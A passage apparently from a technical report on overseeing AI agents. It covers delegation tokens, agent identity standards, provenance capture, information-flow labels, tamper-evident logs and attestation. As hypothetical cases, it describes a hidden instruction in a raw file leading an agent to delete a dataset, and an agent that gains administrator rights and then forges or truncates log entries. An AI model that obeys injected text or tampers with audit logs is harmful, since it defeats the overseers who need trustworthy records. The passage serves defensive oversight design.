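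The new token can have either of two meanings. With *impersonation*, the program receives a token that identifies only the user, and the next service can't distinguish the two. With *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the user and the program acting for them. The `act` claim, short for "actor", identifies the program. After two exchanges, one `act` claim sits inside another. If H2's scheduler obtained such a token for the night job, its main claims might be:

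```
{
  "aud": "storage-service",
  "iss": "company-login-server",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduler-h2",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-h0"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the service that should accept the token and the server that issued it. The outer `sub` identifies the user the work is for. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, H2's scheduler, and the inner `act` identifies the earlier actor, the agent on H0.

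Under the standard, a service making an access decision must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Prior actors are "informational only". If the storage provider followed the standard, it therefore couldn't refuse the deletion on the grounds that an AI agent had submitted the job, but it could record the agent's identity, which attribution requires.

The authorization server decides whether the token contains the delegation chain at all. If the scheduler sends the user's token without its own, the result can only be impersonation. The standard also doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so an overseer with two tokens may need the authorization server's log to establish that one came from the other.

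In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. Two companies could both support the `act` claim and still lose the agent's identity in an exchange between them. The draft defines six variants, including one that discloses the full chain and one that discloses only part of it. Partial disclosure protects a company's internal arrangements but may hide the link an overseer needs.

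### Proposals for agent identity

A token can identify an agent only if the agent has its own identity, and most don't. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies and describes the agent, and the third is a delegation token that the user signs to authorise the agent to act. The delegation token lists the agent's privileges and the conditions under which they are valid. A service checks that the delegation token refers to valid versions of the other two before it grants access.

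*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), favors combining existing standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential. The language model must not have access to the credential, so that a malicious instruction can't make the model reveal it. The draft rejects static API keys for agents, partly because a key doesn't establish who is using it. It also requires audit records to include the agent, the user or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and an identifier for the request.

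An IETF working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and had replaced it with its own version by September 2026. Details remain unsettled. For instance, the July draft puts the agent's identity in a claim named `client_id`, while token exchange puts the acting party in `act`, so an overseer's software would have to handle both. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors and specify what type of entity each one is.

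The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in to websites, published a survey of the problem, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). It covers the tools available for today's agents and sets out an agenda for more autonomous ones. One of the foundation's ideas is to have an agent act openly on a user's behalf instead of posing as the user. Otsuka and colleagues object that this approach relies on asking a person for consent through a separate channel, which can't keep up with how fast agents work.

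The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly ask questions, including how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation in a way nobody can later deny. The initial project excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project is still collecting comments, and NIST has not yet produced its planned practical guide.

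Other designs have each participant sign its own step. In *HDP* (2026), a token begins with a record of the person, the scope of their authorisation and the session, and each agent in the chain adds a signed entry. Any recipient can then check the whole chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes signing at every step as strong evidence, but warns that operators can't always enforce it across mixed systems. For example, the chain stops at H2's scheduler if the scheduler is too old to add a signature.

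Who has to sign also matters. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three designs for delegation chains that cross between organisations. In two of them, the receiving organisation alone can add the link to its parent, so a thief who stole its key could make a rogue job look as if another organisation had ordered it. The third requires both organisations to sign, so one stolen key is not enough to forge the link.

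### The shared account on H2

The night job currently runs with the shared account's static key. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo explain that a static key doesn't prove who is using it, and that sharing credentials makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Mishra and Sharad's fifth premise holds here because the storage service's log contains the account, but the account doesn't encode the grant.

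A grant identifier in the job description would show which authority was behind the deletion, but another team could copy the identifier into its own job. All storage requests from H2 would therefore have to pass through a gateway that checked each identifier with its issuer.

With token exchange, the agent would submit the job with a token that identified both the user and itself. At 2 a.m. the scheduler would swap this token for one like the example above and pass it to the job. The storage log could then attribute the deletion to the user, through the agent and the scheduler. This works on several conditions:

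- The agent must have its own identity on H0. If it ran under the user's local account with the user's credentials, the chain would end at the user, and the overseer couldn't tell from the token whether the user or the agent submitted the job.
- The agent's token must still be valid about ten hours later, or the scheduler must have a safe way to renew it.
- The storage service must log the whole `act` claim. Kasselman and colleagues' minimum audit record has a place for one agent and one user or system. For the night job, a service might fill these with the scheduler and the user, which would leave out the agent.
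- The old key must stop working. Otherwise any program on H2 could keep using it, and its entries in the log would look exactly as they do now.

Combined jobs cause a further problem because a token has one main subject. If the scheduler merged the agent's rebuild with the other team's work and ran both under a single token, the log would attribute everything to one team's user, and the entry could be false despite looking precise. To avoid this, the scheduler would have to use a separate token for each team's part, which may be impossible if the program processes both datasets together.

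The organisation can get part of the benefit much sooner by giving each team its own service account, which takes no new standards. This would show which team's job deleted the dataset, but it would not distinguish two grants within one team, or an agent from the colleague who started it.

### Authority, intent and legal responsibility

Even a complete chain from the deletion back to the user doesn't show that the user wanted last year's dataset deleted. The agent may have misunderstood the request or followed an instruction that someone had hidden in the raw data. In both cases the agent acted under the user's grant, and Mishra and Sharad's method attributes the deletion to that grant without judging intent.

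Their records can at least help an overseer see where to look. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales data, searches customer records, reads a table of employees' pay, and posts a breakdown in a widely read channel. All four actions belong to one grant. A simple rule could flag the last two, because the agent moved to more sensitive data and then shared it without any new approval. A similar rule could flag the night job's first deletion. To find out why that deletion happened, the overseer would still need to read the transcript and ask the user.

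It may also be unclear whether the grant permitted the deletion. A request to "rebuild the dataset" could reasonably be read as including or excluding removal of the old version. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to translate such a request into specific permissions before the agent starts, but their draft doesn't include a method for doing so. If the permissions are too broad, the agent can do something that its token allows but its user would have forbidden.

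A signed approval is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. The delegation token proposal relies on the user's signature to ensure that the user knowingly granted the listed privileges, but NIST warns that agents which ask for approval too often teach people to click "allow" without thinking. A user who approved 40 requests in one afternoon may not have noticed that one of them covered deletion.

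Legal responsibility depends on further facts, so the principal named in the log is not necessarily at fault. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate. The agent has no legal personality, so it can't be liable itself, but courts can still apply ordinary contract and negligence law to the people and companies involved. For the deleted dataset, a court might find that the user made a reasonable request and that the organisation was careless to let an account shared by several teams delete all their data.

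## Tracking where data came from and where it went

Suppose a month after the rebuild, someone finds customers' phone numbers in one of the raw files on H1, and the organisation has to delete every copy. The overseer may know which requests the rebuild caused and who authorised them, but now needs to know which other files contain data from that file. A trace is a poor guide because it follows requests rather than data. A colleague who downloaded the finished dataset last week started a new trace that doesn't refer to the agent's, so only the data connects the two traces.

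To follow the data, the overseer needs its provenance, which is a record of the processes and inputs that produced it.

### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the standard vocabulary for such records, has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file as it stood at one moment. An *activity*, such as a script run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program. The term "responsible party" replaces PROV's "agent" below, to avoid confusion with AI agents.

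The main relations connect these types. An activity *used* one entity, and another entity *was generated by* the activity. The activity *was associated with* a responsible party, who may have *acted on behalf of* someone else. The dataset rebuild then consists of four activities:

| Activity | Entities used | Entities generated | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `clean.sh` on H1 | The raw files; the script | The cleaned files on H1 | The AI agent, on behalf of the user |
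| Copy the files to H0 | The cleaned files on H1 | The copies on H0 | The AI agent, on behalf of the user |
| Upload the files | The copies on H0 | The files in the storage service | The AI agent, on behalf of the user |
| Assemble the dataset on H2 | The files in the storage service; the assembly program | The finished dataset | The shared service account |

Each row's output is the next row's input, so the overseer can trace the data forward or backward. Each copy needs its own entry, even though the contents are the same, because someone deleting phone numbers needs to know about the file on H1, the copy on H0 and the copy in storage. PROV can represent these copies as separate entities, just as it can for a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge.

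A further relation, *was derived from*, connects one entity directly to another. W3C warns that using one entity and generating another is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. If an artist mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. `clean.sh` might likewise read a list of filenames and a settings file without copying anything from them into the cleaned data. PROV provides a way to record a derivation, but not to determine whether one took place.

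### Recording every dependency in the kernel

Whole-system provenance is an attempt to collect these records automatically for an entire computer. A recorder in the kernel logs each file access, new process and use of a socket (a program's end of a network connection) as a link in a graph, without changing the programs.

PASS (2006), short for "provenance-aware storage systems", was an early system of this kind. Hi-Fi (2012) used Linux Security Module hooks, which are points where the kernel consults a security module before allowing access to a file, socket or other object. *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) reports that Hi-Fi slowed a representative workload by only 3%, but that it stored every event, and a single file read could produce many events. Linux Provenance Modules (2015) provided a general framework for building such recorders.

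These systems were hard to maintain. Two developers of a later system, CamFlow, had worked on PASS and Linux Provenance Modules. In both cases they fell behind new kernel versions and eventually declared the code unmaintainable. To avoid this, Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues built CamFlow mostly from existing kernel facilities, as they describe in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017).

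If H1 ran CamFlow, CamFlow would record each read and each write by `clean.sh` as a separate link, whereas Teleport lists the files that were opened. CamFlow adds a new version of a file or process to its graph whenever information flows into it. If the script overwrites a raw file in place, the graph runs from version 1 of the file, through the script, to version 2, so the file never appears to be its own source.

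Programs can also exchange data through shared memory, where the kernel doesn't observe each write. CamFlow therefore assumes that anything a process receives also reaches the memory it shares with other processes. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) extends CamFlow to the threads within a process and treats the process's memory as shared between them.

ExecWeave does the opposite and leaves out a link when the evidence is ambiguous. That caution makes sense for deciding which agent to blame. For deleting phone numbers, including doubtful links is safer, because an extra file takes a few minutes to check but a missed file leaves the numbers in place.

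### Joining two machines' graphs

To follow the cleaned files from H1 to H0, the overseer has to connect the two machines' graphs. CamFlow does this by giving each network packet an identifier made from fields that normally stay the same in transit: the two network addresses, the two port numbers, the protocol, the packet's ID and its TCP sequence number. H1 records the identifier when the packet leaves, and H0 records it when the packet arrives. The packet then appears in both graphs, and the path runs from the file on H1 through the SSH server, the packet and the SSH client to the copy on H0. SSH doesn't have to pass on a trace ID, and its encryption doesn't hide these fields.

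SPADE (2012) was also designed to audit provenance in distributed environments. According to Ma and colleagues, it is built on Linux Audit. If the audit buffer overflows on either of two machines, the records that connect them could therefore be lost.

Matching the two machines' records by packet identifier fails in several common network setups. For example, a router that performs address translation replaces the sender's address, and often the port, so the two machines record different identifiers for the same packet. Pasquier and colleagues suggest comparing the packets' contents, timing or approximate length instead. Comparing contents should work well here because the router normally leaves them unchanged, but CamFlow captures contents only if that option is turned on.

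Tracking data through a proxy is harder because the proxy ends one connection and opens another. If it also decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, as Teleport's recording proxy does, the contents of the two connections won't match either. A recorder on the proxy could link the connections, but if one process there handles twenty users' sessions at once, the graph will show possible links from each incoming session to all the outgoing ones.

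When data moves through shared storage, there is no direct connection between the machines to match. H0 uploads the cleaned files in the afternoon, and H2 downloads them at 2 a.m. To link the upload to the download, the overseer needs an identifier for the stored file, such as its name and version number, in both machines' records. The provider's log of reads and writes could also link them, but CloudTrail omits those events by default. As a fallback, both machines can record a hash of each file. Equal hashes are strong evidence that the same content left H0 and reached H2, but not that it travelled through this service.

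If the other machine has no recorder, the graph ends at a network address. Suppose the agent sends a file to H1, which has no recorder, and H1 later sends data to ten other machines. The overseer can assume that all ten received data from the file, which is probably wrong, or that none did, which is unsafe.

### False dependencies

Even on one fully recorded machine, the graph usually contains far more links than there were data transfers. If a process reads 200 files and then writes 50, the kernel's records allow 200 × 50 = 10,000 links between inputs and outputs. If each output came from four of the inputs, only 200 of those links (2%) are true.

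The order of events rules out some possible links between inputs and outputs, because an output can't depend on a file that the process had not yet read. If the process reads four files, writes one from them, and does this 50 times with different files, 5,100 possible links remain, of which 96% are false.

For `clean.sh`, the number depends on how the script works. If a single process reads and cleans the 412 files one after another, the records allow 412 × 413 / 2 = 85,078 links, although only 412 are true. If the file with the phone numbers was the 100th, the cleaned versions of that file and the 312 after it would all appear to contain its data. If the script instead starts a separate program for each file, each program has one input and one output, and the graph contains little more than the true links.

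Copying the files to H0 can undo this advantage. One SSH client receives all 412 files over one connection and writes them to disk, so each copy again appears to depend on every file that arrived before it. Copying doesn't change a file, so the overseer can easily match each copy to its original by comparing hashes, but this doesn't work for a step that transforms the data.

#### Splitting a program's run into units

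ProTracer reduces false links by dividing a long run into shorter pieces. Many programs spend most of their time in a loop that handles one request or click per round. An earlier system, BEEP, used this pattern, which its developers had observed in more than 100 open-source programs. BEEP marks the start and end of each round and treats the round as a separate *unit*, whose outputs depend only on its own inputs. It also tracks certain connections between units, such as a queue that passes work from one to another. If the program with 200 inputs handled four of them in each of 50 units, the 10,000 possible links would fall to 200.

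ProTracer keeps BEEP's units but logs less. It tracks which sources have reached each unit and writes a log entry only when the unit changes a file or sends data. In a test with five emulated users, it averaged 13 MB of logs a day, compared with about 1 GB for BEEP. It slowed servers by less than 7%. ProTracer's graph of a simulated phishing attack had 305 nodes, compared with 864 in BEEP's. The difference comes mostly from removing redundant events, since BEEP already divided programs into units.

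The method is less suited to scripts that an agent has just written. ProTracer finds the loops by observing a program in training runs, and if it finds none, it treats the whole run as one unit. An agent may run a script a minute after writing it, which leaves no opportunity for training.

#### Replaying the relevant processes

*Rain* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2017) tracks data through a program instruction by instruction, which can distinguish a file the program only read from one it sent. Doing this while programs run slows them by a factor of 4 to 20, so Rain at first records only system calls and whatever else it needs to repeat a run exactly, such as network input and random numbers. When an investigator asks about a particular file or connection, Rain uses the system-call graph to select the processes that could matter and replays only those, with full tracking.

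Ji and colleagues tested this on five simulated attacks and ran three analyses of each. The table compares the share of false links when every output is assumed to depend on all earlier inputs with the share after replay.

| Attack | False links before replay | False links after replay |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension that steals and alters files | 56% to 69% | 0% |
| Program that maps the local network | 67% to 85% | 0%, 13% and 23% |
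| Program that captures the screen | 77% to 91% | 0% |
| Program that takes pictures with the camera | 30% to 44% | 0% |
| Program that records through the microphone | 29% to 48% | 0% |

In the first attack, the browser read several sensitive files but sent only one to the attacker, which Rain identified. The errors in the second attack came from control flow, where a value influences which instructions run without being copied. Tracking this influence can mark too much data as affected.

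Recording for replay added 3.2% to the running time of a processor benchmark, but up to 50% for programs that mainly read and write data, as a job like `clean.sh` does. The recordings and logs took up 2.5 to 4 GB a day on a desktop computer. One analysis of the browser attack covered about three hours of activity, replayed 34 of 720 groups of processes, and took 51 minutes. That delay is acceptable for an investigation but too long for a monitor that has to approve an upload.

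#### Carrying tags between machines

Rain treats other machines as black boxes, but its successor, RTAG, extends the method to several hosts. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* that joining system-call graphs by network session alone would produce too many false links. RTAG therefore puts a small tag in the network packets so that investigators can later match data leaving one machine with data arriving at another. The tags use less than 0.05% of the bandwidth.

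A naive replay of an SSH session would have to keep pausing the client and server to wait for each other, because each side's data depends on the other's. RTAG gives each replay temporary local tags and connects them afterwards, so the machines can replay independently. This cut analysis time by 60% to 90% compared with earlier systems.

The test case resembles what an agent's overseer might face. A malicious code repository installs a script on a developer's machine. The script reads the developer's private SSH key and two system files, and the version-control program git sends the data to a shared server during an ordinary `git push`. The server forwards the data to the attacker, so the developer's machine never contacts an unknown address. Starting from the attacker's address, RTAG traced the data back through the server to the private key and one system file, and correctly excluded the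 other. This worked because both machines were recording. If an agent pushed to a server run by another company, the trace would end at that server.

### What a language model adds to the problem

An AI agent's harness is harder to analyse than a browser or a script. Suppose the agent reads 200 files into its context and writes 50. The harness sends the conversation to the model, receives text and saves it, so the kernel's records again leave 10,000 possible links between files read and files written. Analysing each turn separately doesn't narrow these down, because each turn normally includes the earlier conversation.

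Instruction-level replay wouldn't help much either, even if the model provider allowed it. A language model computes each word of its output from all the text in its context, so the tracking would mark every output as dependent on every input. Each file did enter the calculation, but most may have made no difference to the result.

Finding out which file made a difference requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, distinguishes this kind of dependence from links that software can log directly. A harness can log that a model call used a file, but more detailed logging will never show that the file changed the outcome. That takes an experiment, such as rerunning the step without the file, or a system that tracks the flow of information while the agent runs.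 The survey therefore recommends that, when resources are limited, developers make steps replayable rather than log every token.

Such experiments take many model calls because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single rerun per file is not enough. Ten reruns for each of 200 files would take 2,000 calls to explain one decision. The result could still be misleading, because if two files contain the same hidden instruction, removing either one changes nothing and both appear harmless.

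The agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions. Sources the agent cites should therefore go into the provenance graph as the agent's claims, separate from links the harness recorded.

In the dataset rebuild, ordinary programs cleaned, copied and uploaded the files, and the model received only short messages such as the line about 412 files. The overseer can therefore trace the phone numbers through those programs without knowing how the model reached its decisions. The overseer could not do this if the agent had pasted the records into its context and written out cleaned versions itself. An organisation that cares about lineage has good reason to make its agents process data with programs wherever they can.

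Tracing how data influenced the agent's commands remains a problem. If the agent opened a raw file to check its format, and the file contained a hidden instruction to delete last year's dataset, that instruction could have led the agent to add a deletion command to the job description. The transcript would show that the agent read the file and later wrote the command, but not whether it wrote the command because of the file.

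### Labels that restrict where data can go

Software attaches an information-flow label to data, passes the label on to anything the data might have influenced, and blocks transfers that the label forbids. Because the label follows every possible link, nobody has to work out which one was real.

DStar, which Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, in *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control*, presented in 2008, does this across several machines. A label is a set of categories. *Secrecy* categories limit who may receive data, and *integrity* categories limit who may have influenced it. Label L₁ can flow to label L₂, written L₁ ⊑ L₂, if L₂ contains every secrecy category in L₁ and L₁ contains every integrity category in L₂. When process S sends message M to process R, DStar requires

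L_S ⊑ L_M ⊑ L_R.

Suppose the raw file has a secrecy category called `phone`. A process on H1 needs `phone` in its own label to read the file, and its messages must then have `phone` too. The job on H2 can receive them only if its label also contains `phone`, so the finished dataset gets the category too. A program on a colleague's laptop can't receive the dataset unless its label contains `phone`. Only a process that *owns* the category may ignore this restriction. The organisation could give ownership to a small program that removes phone numbers and checks the result.

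Integrity categories could protect the night job. If H2's job requires a category called `checked`, it will accept a job description only from a sender that has or owns that category. A process with `checked` in its label can receive only `checked` data, so an agent that reads arbitrary web pages can't have the category. Someone who owns the category would have to approve the agent's job description before H2's job would accept it.

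Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which handles all DStar traffic on the network. The other machines have to trust it to do three things:

- keep track of the labels and ownership of every process on its machine
- stop those processes from sending or receiving messages that their labels forbid
- exchange a message with another exporter only if that exporter is trusted with the message's categories

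Signed certificates establish this trust separately for each category, so there is no central authority. An intruder who takes over H2's exporter can disclose or corrupt any data that H2 sends or receives through DStar, but data in categories that nobody entrusted to H2 stays protected.

The exporter relies on the operating system to enforce labels between local processes. The research systems HiStar and Flume do this, but DStar's Linux version has to trust all the software on the machine. If H1 runs Linux, an agent with a shell there could read the file with the phone numbers and send it out through an ordinary connection. Zeldovich and colleagues suggest running the least trusted programs on HiStar or Flume and connecting them to existing Linux servers. For an agent, that would mean replacing the operating system on the machines where it has a shell. The storage service would also need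 an exporter, or the organisation would have to encrypt the files before uploading them.

Labels also spread quickly through an AI agent. Once its context contains one file with the category `phone`, everything it writes afterwards needs that category, including a notice that the job is finished. After a few days of work on different projects, the agent might be unable to send anything to anyone.

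Newer designs apply information-flow control inside the agent. According to Wang and colleagues, CaMeL separates control flow from data flow and restricts how external data can influence the agent's behaviour. Text in a raw file might then supply a value for one of the agent's steps, but it shouldn't be able to add a step that deletes a dataset. Fides attaches confidentiality and integrity labels and enforces them while the agent runs.

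Both designs depend on the software running the agent on H0 to keep the separation or the labels intact. To protect the night job as well, H0 would have to send the labels with the job, and H2 would have to enforce them ten hours later. An ordinary SSH command or job description has no place for them, so the organisation would need something like DStar's exporters on both machines.

Wang and colleagues found little work that combines detailed provenance from many sources with several uses for it, such as checking an agent's claims, controlling its tool calls and auditing its runs. In their survey, systems that check whether sources support an agent's statements mostly cover retrieved documents and final answers, while systems that control tool calls often don't check for such support. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests a complete chain of provenance. Their selection is not exhaustive,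 and 17 of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed. Many of those 17 are in the areas closest to an overseer's needs, such as enforcement during a run. The descriptions of the recording systems they compared mention no signatures or other protection against later changes, so anyone who relies on such a record has to trust whoever stores it.

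## Showing that a remote record is genuine

Suppose H1's administrators send the overseer a copy of its audit log, and one entry shows the agent's session deleting a raw file. By calling this entry genuine, the overseer could mean any of four things:

- Nobody has altered the entry since H1 wrote it.
- The entry came from H1, and not from someone who wanted to blame the agent.
- The entry was true when H1 wrote it, so the agent's session really did delete the file.
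- The log leaves nothing out, such as an administrator restoring the file a minute later.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among the claims companies commonly make. That sentence combines two claims, completeness and tamper-proofing, that need different evidence.

A digital signature, for example, is a code that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If H1 signs each entry, a valid signature shows that the entry is unaltered and came from a holder of H1's key. But H1 can sign a false entry as easily as a true one, and an event that H1 never logged has no signature to check. Other methods have different gaps:

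| Method | Unaltered | From H1 | True when written | Nothing left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on each entry | Yes | Yes, while only H1 has the key | No | No |
| Entries linked by hashes, with a checkpoint stored elsewhere | Yes, up to the checkpoint | Only if H1 also signs | No | Reveals the removal of entries up to the checkpoint, but not events that H1 never logged |
| Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of the software H1 loaded | No | Can tie the signing key to a particular recorder | Indirectly, if that recorder works properly | Indirectly, if that recorder works properly |
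| A second record, from a system the agent can't write to | Can expose a change | No | Can confirm or contradict the entry | Can expose omissions of events that the second system records |

### Hash chains and forward-secure logs

A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 510 of H1's log, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 511.

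An intruder who can write to the log file can edit entry 510 and hide the change by recomputing every later hash. The overseer therefore needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash that the intruder can't change. If H0 stored the hash of entry 520, the rewritten chain will have a different hash there, and the overseer will know that entry 520 or an earlier entry has changed.

Entries newer than the last checkpoint remain exposed. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed this with a key that changes after every entry. The machine that keeps the log starts by sharing a secret key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out encryption, it then makes three calculations for each entry j with content Dⱼ:

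- Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ) extends the hash chain.
- Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ) is an authentication code, which nobody can compute without the key Aⱼ.
- Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ) is the next key, which overwrites Aⱼ.

Suppose the agent gains administrator rights on H1 just after entry 520. H1's memory now contains A₅₂₁ and no earlier key. To edit entry 510 without detection, the agent would need new codes for entries 510 to 520, starting with key A₅₁₀. Getting that key from A₅₂₁ would mean reversing the hash eleven times, which is infeasible. If the agent edits the entry anyway, the trusted machine, which can compute every key from A₀, will find that the codes stop matching at entry 510. A log with this property is called forward-secure.

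Entries written after the takeover have no such protection. The agent can use A₅₂₁ to write a false entry 521 with a valid code, then derive A₅₂₂ from A₅₂₁ and forge later entries the same way. No cryptographic method can prevent this, because the agent now controls what the compromised machine logs. If the agent takes over after H1 has written entry 520 but before H1 has replaced the key, it can forge that entry too.

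The agent can also delete entries, which a forward-secure log can reveal but not prevent. If the agent cuts the log after entry 515, it can't continue the log without A₅₁₆, so the log ends there. A normal shutdown adds a closing entry, and the trusted machine would notice that it's missing, but a crash could leave a log in the same state. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion takes write-once storage, such as a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

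Their method is meant for machines that are often offline. If the connection is reliable, they recommend sending each entry to the trusted machine at once. Otherwise, how often entries are sent should depend on how often a compromise is likely. An agent might get from its first login to administrator rights within minutes, so an overseer should probably send H1's entries continuously and rely on the forward-secure log only during network outages. Machines can also store each other's latest Y values. If H2's log contains H1's value from 16:05, an intruder would have to rewrite both logs to change what H1 recorded before then.

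### Proving that an entry is in a Merkle tree

A forward-secure log works only if the machine is trustworthy at first. The storage provider's log is a harder case because the provider writes the log, holds the keys and might want to change past entries to hide a failure. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach designed a log for an untrusted operator. The operator publishes a signed summary of the whole log after each event, and outsiders can demand proof that the summaries are consistent with each other.

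The summary is the top hash, or root, of a Merkle tree. For a log of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, the tree looks like this:

```
                  root
              /          \
         h0123            h4567
         /   \            /   \
      h01     h23      h45     h67
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h0  h1  h2  h3   h4  h5  h6  h7
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each entry, and every value above it is the hash of the two values below. Suppose entry 3 records the upload of a cleaned file, and the overseer already has the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the provider sends it with three hashes: h2, h01 and h4567. The overseer then makes these calculations:

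1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h2 and h3 together to get h23.
3. Hash h01 and h23 together to get h0123.
4. Hash h0123 and h4567 together, and compare the result with the root.

If the provider had changed a single character of entry 3, the result would not match. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes.

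The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies that software puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, an operator could present two hashes from inside the tree as if they were an entry.

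Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. At the slower rate, it could log the 41,200 program starts from one version of `clean.sh` in about 24 seconds.

### Consistency proofs and outside witnesses

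An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree with a particular root. To show that the tree still contains everything it contained last week, the provider also has to supply a consistency proof, which connects an old root to a new one.

Suppose the overseer saved the root, h0123, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries, and the provider sends h4567. The overseer hashes h0123 and h4567 together and checks that the result matches the new root. If the provider had changed, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, the two would not match.

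If the old log had three entries, the proof is slightly longer, and the provider sends h2, h3, h01 and h4567. The overseer rebuilds the old root from h01 and h2, and the new root from all four hashes. For a log that has grown to a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

A provider can still deceive readers by keeping two trees. If entry 5 records the deletion of last year's dataset, the provider could show that tree to auditors and show the overseer another in which entry 5 is a harmless read. Each tree has its own root and produces valid proofs, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

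The readers can expose the deception by comparing roots. Two different roots for a log of eight entries, both signed by the provider, prove that it has shown two histories. Crosby and Wallach require anyone who adds an event to pass the resulting summary to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. They also warn that an operator who knows which events nobody will check can tamper with them without being caught.

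An outside party called a witness can make this comparison routinely. It stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. It doesn't need to read the entries. If the overseer accepts only roots signed by three of five witnesses, a provider with two histories needs six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign roots from both histories, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

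The IETF's work on supply-chain transparency extends this approach beyond website certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that accepts signed statements about products such as software, adds them to an append-only log, and returns a receipt proving that each one is there. A company can still sign a false statement, but it can't easily deny or hide the statement later. A related IETF specification for receipts also covers proof that an item is not yet in a database. For an overseer, such a proof shows only that nobody registered an event, which may still have happened.

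The architecture covers software and other products, not an agent's calls to services. It could still help with H1. If the supplier of H1's recorder registers a hash of each release, the overseer can check that the copy on H1 matches what the supplier published to everyone else.

### Attesting to the recorder on H1

To make that check, the overseer has to find out which recorder H1 is running without simply trusting H1's answer. Remote attestation is a way for one machine to give another believable evidence about its own software. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the parties involved. For H1, the roles might be:

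| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | H1, through an isolated security chip and its startup software |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware or keys | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that evidence should match | The suppliers of the kernel and the recorder |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values under a policy | A service run by the organisation's security team |
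| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The jump host, which lets agents connect to H1 only after a good result |

The evidence consists largely of measurements, typically hashes of software. Each layer measures the next before starting it. Code in H1's read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure the recorder. The verifier also sends a random number for H1 to include in the signed evidence, so nobody can replay an old answer.

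If every measurement matches, the verifier has good evidence that H1 started an approved kernel and an approved recorder, provided that the layers below worked correctly and the signing key stayed secret. Attackers have broken this kind of hardware's protections before, particularly when they had physical access to it.

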